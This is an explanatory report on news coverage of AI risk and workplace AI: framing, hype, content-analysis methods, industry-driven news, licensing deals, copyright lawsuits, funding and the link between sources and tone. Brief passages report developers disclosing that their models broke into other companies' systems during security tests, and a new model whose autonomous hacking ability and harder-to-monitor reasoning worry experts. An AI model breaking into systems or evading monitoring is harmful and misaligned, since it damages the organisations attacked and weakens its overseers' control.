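# How the News Media Cover AI Risk and Workplace AI, and What the Public Makes of It

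## News coverage of AI risk: the basic ideas and how researchers measure it

Journalists regularly write about artificial intelligence (AI) as a product, an industry, a tool for work and a danger. Communication researchers measure this coverage by counting articles and recording whom reporters quote and what the articles praise or warn of. They also use experiments and polls to find out whether the coverage changes what readers think. The field is young but growing. In *The coverage of AI in the news media*, Sanguinetti (2025) reviewed 55 peer-reviewed articles from 2020 to 2025 and found that research output rose steadily over that time.

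In late summer 2026, news stories presented GPT-6 Astra as both a tool and a danger. The AI model, from ChatGPT maker OpenAI, can operate a computer's programs for its user to fill in forms, update customer records and edit spreadsheets. The full headline of TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*, from 4 September, also describes the model as "a great tool for businesses but experts have their concerns". Despite the mention of concerns, this is mostly enhancement framing, which presents an AI product as a helper that makes a worker better or faster. Compton (2026) uses this framing more plainly in *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, a Fox Business story with a summary line about users who can automate digital tasks "more efficiently".

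Four weeks earlier, the Indian daily Business Standard had run a Reuters story, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, and the newspaper's staff may have reworded the headline. According to the story, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was able to find and exploit serious software flaws, or attack well-defended targets, with no human involved.

OpenAI was the main source for both stories. It supplied the office examples and announced the possible "critical" rating, but the reporters picked out different details. Someone who read only TechRadar would have come away with a quite different idea of the software from someone who read only Reuters. This raises the questions of how often each kind of story appears, who supplies it, and whether the difference affects what readers believe.

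### Present harm and long-term risk

"Danger" from AI can mean either present harm or long-term risk. Present harm is damage AI already does, such as fraud, deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people), biased decisions or loss of privacy. Long-term risk is the possibility that future, more capable AI causes a catastrophe, in the extreme case human extinction, because people lose control of it or someone misuses it on a large scale.

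Some stories belong to both. Reuters also mentioned that OpenAI, Anthropic (a rival developer) and Meta had disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems during security tests. Those break-ins had already happened, whereas the "critical" label is a judgement about what a model could do without human help, which is much closer to the worry about losing control.

A count of "AI risk" stories can combine very different kinds of coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) draws on 12,385 articles on AI risks from 105 news sites in six countries. Its search terms included "deepfake", "facial recognition", "predictive policing", "driverless car" and "autonomous weapon". A newspaper that reported every self-driving car crash and one that ran weekly warnings of extinction could both add many articles to such a total.

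### Agenda-setting, framing and hype

Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which subjects people think important, as distinct from what they think about them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw gave the effect its name in 1972, in *The agenda-setting function of mass media*. They had asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the key issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, and the voters' ranking closely matched the amount of attention that the news had given to each issue. (A match like this leaves open who was following whom, since editors also respond to what worries their readers.)

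For example, on 3 September 2026, Compton at Fox Business, Franzen at VentureBeat (*'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026) and Forlini at Fortune (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026) all covered the Astra launch. Two days earlier, Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) at Axios had reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. A reader who saw several of these stories might well rank AI higher among the issues that matter this year, whether she thought Astra marvellous, frightening or a waste of money.

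Framing concerns that second part, the judgement. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, uses Robert Entman's 1993 definition, in which a writer frames a subject by selecting parts of it and making them "more salient", or more noticeable, in the text. Entman also listed four things a frame may contain: the definition of a problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral evaluation and a recommended treatment. The Reuters story contains at least the problem (a model that may be able to attack on its own) and the treatment (tighter security, isolated test environments), but hardly any moral evaluation.

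Scholars also distinguish emphasis frames from equivalence frames. Emphasis frames differ in which facts they include, as in the TechRadar and Reuters coverage. Equivalence frames present the same facts in different words. For example, TechRadar reported that Astra scored 92.7% on a test of whether a model knows where to click on a screen, but it could have reported just as accurately that Astra got about one in fourteen wrong.

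Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar argued in 2016 that definitions of framing built on salience are "too loose to have practical value". Graves-Sandriman replies with tests from Cappella and Jamieson: a frame must have identifiable features of language, be common in journalism, be easy to tell from other frames, and be recognisable to somebody besides the researcher. She complains that several published studies of AI and big data claim to have found frames but list topics instead. This seems fair, since "surveillance" is a topic that an article could treat as a scandal or as a service to the police. Many studies of AI news avoid the problem with a simpler distinction, between articles that dwell mainly on AI's benefits (benefit framing) and those that dwell mainly on its problems and risks (cost framing).

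In everyday speech, hype means exaggeration. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), a study of three American newspapers, uses a stricter meaning from the sociology of expectations. This branch of sociology looks at how promises about a technology affect what people do now. For example, a confident forecast attracts investors, whose money then helps make it come true. Hype in this sense requires both extravagant positive language (revolutions, breakthroughs, superlatives) and rising media attention. The rise is relative, so a subject with only 50 articles a year can qualify if it had far fewer before. The study proposes the term "massive-scale hype" for cases where the absolute volume of coverage is also large.

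Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed a press briefing on the Astra launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and Franzen put them in the headline. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To tell whether the launch was also hype in the sociologists' sense, researchers would need to compare the number of articles before and after it. They would not need to know whether Brockman was right, because a promise can be hype when it is made and still come true.

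Vicsek and colleagues also do not count as hype what Clea Bourne has called "doomsday hype", the combination of very high expectations of AI's powers with catastrophic predictions. Other researchers do. Two teams could therefore agree on what a set of articles warning of extinction says and still disagree about whether the coverage was hyped.

### How a content analysis works

Most quantitative claims about news coverage come from content analysis, in which researchers sort a sample of articles into defined categories, by hand or with software, and count the articles in each. The choices they make at each step can change the result.

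Researchers start by searching a news archive, and a narrow search misses relevant articles. Graves-Sandriman searched the headlines and opening lines of British newspapers for "generative AI" (systems that produce text, images or sound) and its variants. She got 320 results, or 240 after removing duplicates. The earliest dates from 13 March 2023, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November. British papers were surely writing about ChatGPT that winter, presumably using other terms for it.

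Broad searches for news about AI return irrelevant articles. In *The Many Morals of AI*, a comparison of AI news across four world regions, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 news organisations for "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" and collected 48,201 articles. Some were about Air India, and others only touched on AI. Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, found that 52% of the people in its study had visited at least one news page with an AI-related term on it, and that most of those articles mentioned AI only in passing.

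So the next step is to filter the articles. Piper and Pearman tried four methods on 100 articles that they had labelled by hand. The best one had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extract each article's three central topics, and kept the article if AI was among them. That left 8,924 articles, fewer than one in five. The method's F1 score was 0.85. F1 combines precision (the share of the articles kept that belong) with recall (the share of the articles that belong that are kept), and a perfect filter scores 1. If precision were also 0.85, about 1,300 of the 8,924 articles would not belong. The 12,924 articles about AI reported in the paper's abstract include 4,000 that the filter had rejected, which the researchers put back in for comparison.

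The researchers then need a coding sheet, a list of questions to answer for every article. Vicsek and colleagues used a sheet with 40 variables. These covered whether an article mentioned benefits or costs and of what type, whether it used the language of hype or disappointment, whom it cited, and whether it dealt with the past, present or future. They counted a benefit or cost whether the article presented it as certain or merely possible, unless the article called it unlikely, so "AI may one day cure cancer" and "AI finds tumours" would both count as benefits.

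Applying such a sheet takes judgement. TechRadar's Astra story would get a yes for benefits, and also a yes for costs because it reports OpenAI's admission that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The costs in the Reuters story are obvious, but it also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to make the model generally available and does not want to keep powerful models for a chosen few. One coder might count that as a benefit and another might not.

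For this reason researchers have several people code the same articles and then check how well they agree. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed among the coders, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if their answers had been assigned to the articles at random. Alpha is 1 when the coders always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of 0.80 or more and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80.

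Suppose two coders read ten articles and answer yes or no to "Does benefit framing dominate?" They both say yes to five, both say no to four, and split on one. The observed disagreement is 1 in 10, or 0.10. Together they give 20 answers, 11 yes and 9 no. The chance that two answers drawn at random from those 20 differ is 2 × 11 × 9 / (20 × 19), or about 0.52. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10/0.52, or about 0.81.

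| Question (ten articles, two coders) | Both yes | Both no | Split | Plain agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does benefit framing dominate? | 5 | 4 | 1 | 90% | 0.81 |
| The same, with one more split | 5 | 3 | 2 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Does the article mention AI catastrophe? | 1 | 8 | 1 | 90% | 0.63 |

The last row matters most for long-term risk. If few articles mention catastrophe, two coders who almost always say no will agree on nearly every article, so plain agreement means little. One disagreement over a rare yes also lowers alpha a lot, so counts of rare subjects are less reliable than counts of common ones. The three graduate students who coded for Vicsek's study reached scores "generally exceeding 0.80", which is good, though some variables may have scored lower.

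Hand coding is slow, and researchers increasingly use software for part of it. The older method is counting words from a list. Graves-Sandriman searched for 235 words and phrases, then reviewed the articles by hand, because a word count ignores context and treats "revolutionary" the same in "a revolutionary tool" and "hardly revolutionary". Piper and Pearman had two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, write a one-sentence moral for each article, reduce it to two or three keywords and label the article's tone as negative, neutral or positive.

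A language model can label thousands of articles, but its answers vary with the wording of the prompt. Piper and Pearman wrote eight versions of their prompt and randomly assigned one to each article, so that no single wording could skew the whole result. They also compared how GPT-4o and Gemini ranked the most common keywords. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the overlap was 0.32 for the top ten keywords and 0.40 for the top hundred, which they describe as low to moderate agreement. Human readers checked the keywords for 100 articles and judged 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant.

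That human check is only partly reassuring, because two quite different keywords can both be relevant to one article. A high relevance score therefore does not show that a person would have chosen the same keyword. Even when the models agree, they may share a bias because they learned from much the same text. Conclusions that hold for both models separately deserve more trust than any single label.

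### Why the dates lag

Papers on news coverage often analyse articles that are a few years old. Vicsek and colleagues published in January 2026 but coded articles from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Piper and Pearman's paper dates from October 2026, and its articles stop in September 2024. Graves-Sandriman's sample ends in December 2023, and she submitted her article in September 2025, so 21 months had passed before peer review began. Filtering articles, training coders and coding take time, but part of the delay can be deliberate. Vicsek's team wanted to study the last year before generative AI changed news coverage of AI.

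Plain counting is much quicker. In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a tally that ran to July of that year (JRC, 2025). But the finer judgements about framing and sources come from the slower studies, so the detailed evidence on AI news is nearly always older than its publication date suggests. A finding from 2021 and 2022 may still hold in 2026, but that needs checking.

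### How much coverage there is

Vicsek and colleagues counted the articles published from 2010 to 2024 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* for which a news database listed AI as a main subject. There were very few until 2015. Coverage rose steadily from about 2016 to a peak in 2019, then fell, with some ups and downs, and recovered before a sharp surge in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Even during the dip, in the twelve months from July 2021, the three papers ran 208 articles with AI as a central topic, about four a week in total. *The Wall Street Journal* published 100 of them.

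This curve does not look like the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which expectations shoot up once, collapse and then settle on a plateau. It also shows that whether a period counts as hype depends heavily on the baseline. Attention in 2021–22 had fallen since 2019, so the period fails the test against that year, but attention was still high compared with the early 2010s. The journalism researcher Felix Simon uses "hype cycle" for a shorter pattern. As Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* summarises it, a new technology sets off wild promises, coverage splits into utopian and dystopian, and more nuanced reporting arrives some months later as interest cools.

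The long-run growth extends beyond three American dailies. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies, most of which found a strong increase in reporting on AI, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

Two counts extend into 2025, but neither is comparable with the newspaper series. JRC found 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025, an average of roughly 6,800 a month, with peaks in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 AI headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, with peaks in October 2024 and January 2025 and a gradual decline towards the middle of the year. Both counts end a year before the break-ins and the Astra warnings of summer 2026.

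## What gets an AI story published

OpenAI prompted each of the Astra stories above, from the August warning to the September launch, and chose their subject and timing. Reporters decided on the details and headlines.

### From announcement to article

In June 2026 the American news site Straight Arrow asked people who study or practise technology reporting why AI stories look so alike. Usually a company announces a new model, or sometimes a study, and a burst of similar articles follows. The company chooses the release date in either case, and a study of how much time a product saves also gives reporters a number for the headline.

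Press offices usually send launch material to reporters under embargo before the public sees it. Reporters may read it and ask questions but agree not to publish until a set time. Executives may also hold a briefing, as OpenAI's did for Astra. An embargo gives careful reporters some time to call outside experts, but all the articles appear at the same moment, so an editor who wants another day of checking will publish after every rival.

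In an exclusive, a company gives a story to only one outlet and hopes for prominent treatment in return. John Coogan and Jordi Hays, who host a daily online technology show called TBPN, say they redirect companies that offer them exclusives. According to TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN*, they suggest taking the scoop to *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* or Bloomberg, then coming on the show to discuss the strategy behind the news.

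Even when the news is an unplanned incident, reporters often work from the company's own account. The developers themselves had disclosed the break-ins that Reuters mentioned in August. A resignation, also unplanned, gives reporters a rarer source, an insider who no longer answers to the press office. One such departure was part of the wave of warnings in September 2026.

### The 2018 figures

The best-known measurement of how much AI news starts with companies dates from December 2018, when the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford published Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*. The study covered eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry also supplied 33% of the unique sources, almost twice as many as universities. Nielsen repeated both figures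 in a later article for the Reuters Institute on how news coverage builds up AI hype.

The products covered included smartphones, running shoes, sex robots and brain preservation, according to *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the study. Some of this coverage was hardly about AI, such as a newspaper story about a shoe that a company said contained AI.

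Industry made up 33% of the unique sources, more than any other group. "Unique" normally means that each source counts once, however many articles quote it. If that is the case here, a chief executive quoted in many articles counts the same as a lecturer quoted in one, and industry voices may have taken up more of the coverage than 33% suggests.

Brennen and Nielsen also concluded that outlets often amplified companies' self-interested claims about AI's value and treated AI mainly as a private commercial matter, which played down what governments could do about it. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination.

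### What later research confirms and revises

Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies. They too found strong growth in coverage, and they concluded that most of the research showed "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nielsen quotes that conclusion in his Reuters Institute article and adds that researchers found much the same in Canada, where journalists covered AI more as business than as science and few critical voices appeared in the established media. So British coverage in 2018 does not look unusual. *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from CAIS, a German centre for internet research, summarises another set of older studies as finding mostly optimistic coverage that focused on benefits.

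*Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) asks how a technology poised to be so disruptive could be welcomed so uncritically. According to its subtitle, the established media shaped AI as a "cold controversy", a dispute that never becomes heated.

Nearly all of this research predates the surge in articles about generative AI, but newer findings on the economic angle are consistent with it. In *Reframing Datafication*, Paganoni and Becerra (2026) analysed English and Spanish news from 2019 to 2024 and found technology as business among the six main narratives.

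Newer work disagrees with earlier work on tone, at least for North America. Vicsek and colleagues found that three leading American newspapers were cautious in 2021 and 2022, and wrote more about everyday uses than speculative futures. Piper and Pearman found that North American AI news leans disproportionately towards cautionary values. Much of the regional difference disappeared once they controlled for the articles' overall negativity, and North American outlets were also more negative in articles that barely concerned AI. Some of the caution therefore seems to come from North American journalism in general rather than from its coverage of AI.

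None of this contradicts the 2018 finding about triggers, because a company announcement can lead to an unfavourable article. The Reuters story in August, for example, followed an OpenAI announcement but was about the danger. A newspaper could be wary of AI throughout its coverage and still let companies decide when it writes about the subject. The 60% figure is for Britain in 2018 and may well have changed since, so it should be quoted with that place and date.

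### Speed, swarming and the missing return visit

Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow that the biggest problem is speed. Companies release things so often that newsrooms cannot keep up, let alone dig into any one of them, and a story that runs even a day late loses much of its value. She also said that Google and Meta can change what their sites show people, and that publishers who depend on those sites for readers feel pressure to produce quickly.

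Charlie Warzel, who writes about technology for *The Atlantic*, says journalists follow much the same people on social media, so a subject that fills their feeds feels like the one the whole world is discussing. He calls this "swarming" and thinks it dates from the Twitter years. He also holds AI executives partly responsible for the coverage, because some of the most prominent ones told the public that their products would put most people out of a job, and reporters would not be doing their jobs properly if they didn't ask about that.

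Felix Simon, the researcher who described the short hype cycle, sees a tendency to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. This is compatible with the caution that Vicsek's team measured, because an article can raise concerns about what a technology will do to people and still trust the company's claims about what it can do. The Reuters story is again a fair example, as its alarming part was OpenAI's assessment of its own model.

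Porto's main complaint is that reporters do not go back to find out whether the product worked, whether anyone adopted it, or whether it solved a problem. In Astra's case, that would mean finding an office that uses the model to update customer records, then asking how many it got wrong and who corrected them. The answers take months to emerge, and by then there is another launch to cover. Press offices also don't send out embargoed notes when a product turns out to be mediocre, so nothing prompts a follow-up.

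These are the impressions of experienced people. A count would be better and would not be hard to do. A researcher could collect every launch story an outlet ran in one month and check whether the outlet wrote about the product's results within a year.

Warzel recommends that journalists concentrate on what is possible now and leave hypotheticals alone. That would help with promises about the office of the future, but it would also discourage stories about long-term risk, which is hypothetical by definition. An editor who applied the rule strictly might have hesitated over the Reuters story.

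### Licensing deals

AI companies now pay some of the news organisations that cover them, fight others in court and own a few outright.

In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed one with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept by the British trade publication Press Gazette. News Corp and the *Financial Times* also have deals with OpenAI. These deals commonly let a chatbot draw on the publisher's articles when answering questions. They also often give the publisher the AI company's technology for building its own products, so the publisher becomes the company's customer too.

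Payment terms differ. Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, signed a usage-based deal with Amazon for its Nova model and Alexa assistant. Under such a deal, a publisher earns more when people use the product more, which gives it a small stake in the product's success that a flat fee would not. Google avoids the word "licensing" and describes its first AI deals with publishers, announced in December 2025, as an extension of existing partnerships, most of which fall under Google News Showcase.

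A market is forming for publishers' articles used in inference, the stage at which a finished model answers people's questions. But Pachal (2026) argues in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* that the buyers set the price. He puts the business of reselling scraped content (articles copied from websites by software) at an estimated $1 billion, and says that very little of it reaches the newsrooms that produced the articles.

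### Lawsuits

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI products. By June 2026, Tobitt had counted around a dozen later claims against OpenAI and around six against Perplexity, an AI search company, the latest from CNN. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement with the company.

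In April 2025 the American courts combined a dozen of the cases against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The main question is whether training a model on copyrighted work is fair use, which in American law allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it someone took, and the effect on the market for the original. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November.

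OpenAI says that its models learn from articles and do not reproduce them. Its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary of the company's October filing. That low rate is relevant to only part of the publishers' case. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers also argue that neither training on their articles nor fetching them to answer users' questions was fair use.

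The sums could be large, since the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, as *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports. The United States government sided with the companies, telling the court that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The National Newspaper Association (2026), whose typical member sells 3,000 to 5,000 copies, sided with the publishers on 30 October, when it joined a brief with the investigative newsroom ProPublica and others. Its chair, Jeremy Gulban, said that if the defence succeeds, "the first loss will be to local news reporting".

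Rulings in other cases have been mixed. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) covers the three American fair use rulings in the table, *Ontario Court of Appeal allows Canadian publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI* (HeadTopics) covers the Ontario ruling, and *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Weld, 2026) covers the December ruling.

| Date | Court | Decision |
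|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | Federal judge, San Francisco | Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but downloading pirated copies was not excused |
| 25 June 2025 | Federal judge, California | Meta won against thirteen authors, who had no meaningful evidence of harm to their market |
| 29 September 2026 | US appeals court, Third Circuit | A start-up's use of legal summaries to train a search tool was not fair use |
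| 13 November 2026 | Ontario Court of Appeal | Canadian news publishers can pursue OpenAI in Ontario |
| 4 December 2026 | US appeals court, Second Circuit | Two media companies can revive claims that OpenAI took their articles to train ChatGPT |

Two of these cases involve news agencies. The legal summaries in the September ruling belong to Thomson Reuters, the parent of Reuters, which reported OpenAI's "critical" warning. The Canadian Press is a plaintiff in the Ontario case and wrote the report on the ruling that HeadTopics republished. That report names the agency among the plaintiffs.

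Suing an AI company could make an outlet's coverage more hostile, because the outlet has a reason to stress the damage AI does. But it also has a reason to believe in AI's abilities. Harm to the market for its work is one of the points a judge weighs, and a publisher argues it best by showing that chatbots are good enough to replace its journalism.

### Grants for AI reporters

Some funding for AI journalism comes from people who want more, and more critical, reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and pays to place them in newsrooms. Its call for fellows, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, describes a programme from June 2026 to May 2027 that includes nine months at a major outlet. The previous year's hosts included *The Guardian*, Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News. The centre posted the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion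 site for a movement in which many people consider AI catastrophe one of the world's most pressing problems.

The centre has changed the wording of its calls for applicants. In *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, the call for the previous round, it wanted applicants "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence", and called journalism a neglected career among people who hope to reduce those risks. For 2026 it asked for people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", which would also suit someone optimistic about AI. In both calls, the centre says that journalists can hold the major AI companies to account and get people to engage with specific policy proposals. An editor might be comfortable with the first aim but less so with the second.

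Tarbell also pays for single stories, with grants of $1,000 to $20,000. The money can cover any reporting cost, including the time of newspapers' own staff reporters as well as freelancers (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*). *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six subjects for the June 2026 round, including accountability reporting on the most advanced AI companies, effects on jobs, military and government use, and developments in China. Long-term risk is not one of the six, although a story about an AI company's safety practices would fit under accountability.

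The Tarbell centre hopes to have supported 1,000 high-quality stories at major outlets by 2029, according to its *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*. Mainstream media publish that many articles on generative AI in under five days, at the rate the European Commission's researchers counted. But 1,000 is nearly five times the 208 articles that three leading American newspapers published on AI in a year. The influence of such grants probably depends on whether other reporters follow up the stories they fund.

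The case for the grants is that they pay for the slow reporting that Porto misses. The objection is that the funder picks the subjects, and last year's call suggests the funder also had a view about which opinions its reporters should start with. Editors still decide what to print, but an editor with a small budget will find it hard to refuse a free reporter on a subject readers want.

### AI companies as owners

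On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, the show that Coogan and Hays host. The price was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by TheWrap. TBPN has about 70,000 viewers per show, according to *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026). Jeff Bezos paid $250 million for *The Washington Post* in 2013, when it sold about 450,000 copies on a weekday. Even at $100 million, OpenAI would have paid about $1,400 per viewer, while Bezos paid about $560 per weekday copy, without adjusting for inflation.

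When OpenAI acquired the tech talk show TBPN, it promised that the show would run its own programming, choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions (OpenAI, 2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI said that the show would be part of its strategy department, under Chris Lehane, and that it wanted to use the team's marketing talent outside the show. Sam Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, 2026).

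The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* calls these promises contradictory. OpenAI pays the staff and can replace them, so the hosts have only as much freedom as OpenAI allows. The company is also closing the show's advertising business, which expected more than $30 million in revenue in 2026, leaving the hosts without an income of their own. In Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026), Lehane answers that the purchase agreement contains the commitment to independence, and that the show will be more effective if people recognise it as independent. That gives OpenAI a real incentive to leave the hosts alone, but the incentive is weakest when OpenAI has a scandal and would rather they talked about something else, which is also when their independence matters most.

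TBPN may not have been very independent to begin with. Coogan had earlier co-founded a company that Altman invested in, and he says the show was "never in the scoop industry". Futrelle quotes a critic who found it indistinguishable from marketing well before the sale. Futrelle also sees the purchase as part of technology firms' wider habit of "going direct", or speaking through blogs and podcasts they control instead of taking reporters' questions. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has done this most insistently, after years of courting the press.

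Ownership of larger news companies probably matters more. *Media Capture* (2026), a report by the American campaign group MediaJustice, describes how Paramount Skydance is acquiring Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN. David Ellison runs Paramount Skydance with backing from the fortune of his father Larry, who founded the software company Oracle. MediaJustice argues that people who build data centres and sell AI are also buying news outlets, funding newsrooms and controlling the platforms where most Americans get their news.

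### Do the ties change coverage?

MediaJustice assumes that the media do not cover fights over data centres and AI honestly. The Decoder and Lehane both argue from incentives but reach opposite conclusions. Incentives give a reason to expect an effect on coverage, but someone still has to check the articles for it.

Vicsek and colleagues found a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discuss their own tools. This is close to measuring how an outlet's contracts affect its coverage, but the result concerns who speaks in an article. The contracts might change whom the outlet's reporters call, which stories its editors drop, or nothing at all.

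A direct test would measure how an outlet's AI coverage changed after it signed a deal, and compare that with the change over the same months at outlets with no deal. The comparison with other outlets is essential because ChatGPT, the break-ins and much else changed everybody's coverage. The researchers would also need to count the stories about the AI partner that competitors ran and the outlet did not, since a newspaper can favor a company by not reporting on it.

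Vicsek's sample would be a useful place to start, because its articles date from before *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and before *The Wall Street Journal*'s owner signed with OpenAI and Meta. Applying the same coding sheet to articles from 2026 would show whether the two papers' coverage has diverged. The comparison couldn't show how Bezos's ownership affected *The Washington Post*, the third paper in the sample, because he had already owned it for eight years when the sample began.

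## Who is quoted, and how that changes the tone

If owners and contracts affect an outlet's AI coverage, they may do so partly through whom its reporters choose to quote. Vicsek and colleagues measured how an article's tone varies with who is quoted. They studied 208 articles published from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, including 100 from *The Wall Street Journal*, 60 from *The New York Times* and 48 from *The Washington Post*.

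Studies of news sources usually sort people by type of employer, such as company, university or government. The coders did this too, but they also recorded whether the people quoted were invested sources, meaning people with a stake in the AI product under discussion. A sales director counts, and so does a professor talking about a system she is building. The professor may own no shares, but she has put years into the work and may be hoping for a grant.

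### Tone by source

The coders judged whether each article dwelt mainly on AI's benefits, mainly on its costs, or on neither. The paper reports the results as percentages, which convert into whole articles like this:

| Whom the article quotes | Benefits dominate | Neither dominates | Costs dominate | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 37 (71.2%) | 4 (7.7%) | 11 (21.2%) | 52 |
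| Invested sources and others | 53 (46.1%) | 25 (21.7%) | 37 (32.2%) | 115 |
| No invested source | 5 (12.2%) | 7 (17.1%) | 29 (70.7%) | 41 |
| All articles | 95 (45.7%) | 36 (17.3%) | 77 (37.0%) | 208 |

The benefit column totals 95 of the 208 articles (37 + 53 + 5), or 45.7% overall. About four in five articles (167) quoted at least one invested source.

Among articles that quoted only invested sources, benefit-led articles outnumbered cost-led ones by more than three to one. When reporters also quoted other people, benefit-led articles still led, but by 53 to 37, and the share of articles in which neither side dominated was almost three times as high. In the 41 articles with no invested source, costs led by nearly six to one. Some of those 41 quote nobody, so their negative tone may partly reflect the writer's own opinion.

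The tone also varied with where the quoted person worked. Of the 155 articles that quoted someone from a company, 51% were mainly about benefits, compared with 43% of the 134 that quoted researchers, programmers and other experts outside companies. The gap is smaller than one might expect, and Vicsek and colleagues explain that the outside experts were often describing things they were developing themselves.

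The critical voices were fewer. Costs dominated in 18 of the 32 articles that quoted a former company employee, such as Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired as co-lead of its ethical AI team after disputes over the technology. They also dominated in 22 of the 35 that quoted a politician or official, and in seven of the eight that quoted an activist. (One article can quote several kinds of people, so these groups overlap.)

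### Does the source set the tone?

The table can't show that quoting only the developer makes a reporter write a kinder article, because the kind of story may determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a new product calls the company that makes it, while one covering a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error calls a lawyer or a campaigner. In both cases, the story sets most of the tone before the reporter calls anyone.

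Reporters can also choose a source to suit a story they have already conceived. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) cites Hagen's 1993 term "opportune witnesses" for experts who help to reinforce a journalist's own argument. A company may also refuse to talk to a reporter who is working on a hostile article, which can leave the article with no invested source. In that case, the article was already hostile before the company declined to be quoted.

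The coders scored the whole article, including the quotes, so a developer's praise pushes the article's score towards benefit framing even if every sentence in the reporter's own voice is neutral.

The newspaper is another possible cause. Benefits dominated in 58% of the articles in *The Wall Street Journal*, against 38.3% in *The New York Times* and 29.2% in *The Washington Post*. If the *Journal* published most of the articles with only invested sources, its friendlier coverage could account for some of the 71.2%. But if sources made no difference, about 58% of those 52 articles should be mainly about benefits even if they all came from the *Journal*, not 71.2%. Likewise, if all 41 articles without an invested source came from the *Post*, about 29% should be mainly about benefits, but only 12.2% were. So the newspaper can hardly explain the whole difference, though the kind of story could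 still explain the rest.

The same comparison also suggests that sources alone don't determine an article's tone. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in AI, 38% of those in *The New York Times* still stressed costs, against 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*. Vicsek and colleagues read these cost-led articles closely and found that the journalists had added negative opinions of their own. However, only 11 articles in this group stressed costs, and the *Journal*'s 7% can represent only one or two of them.

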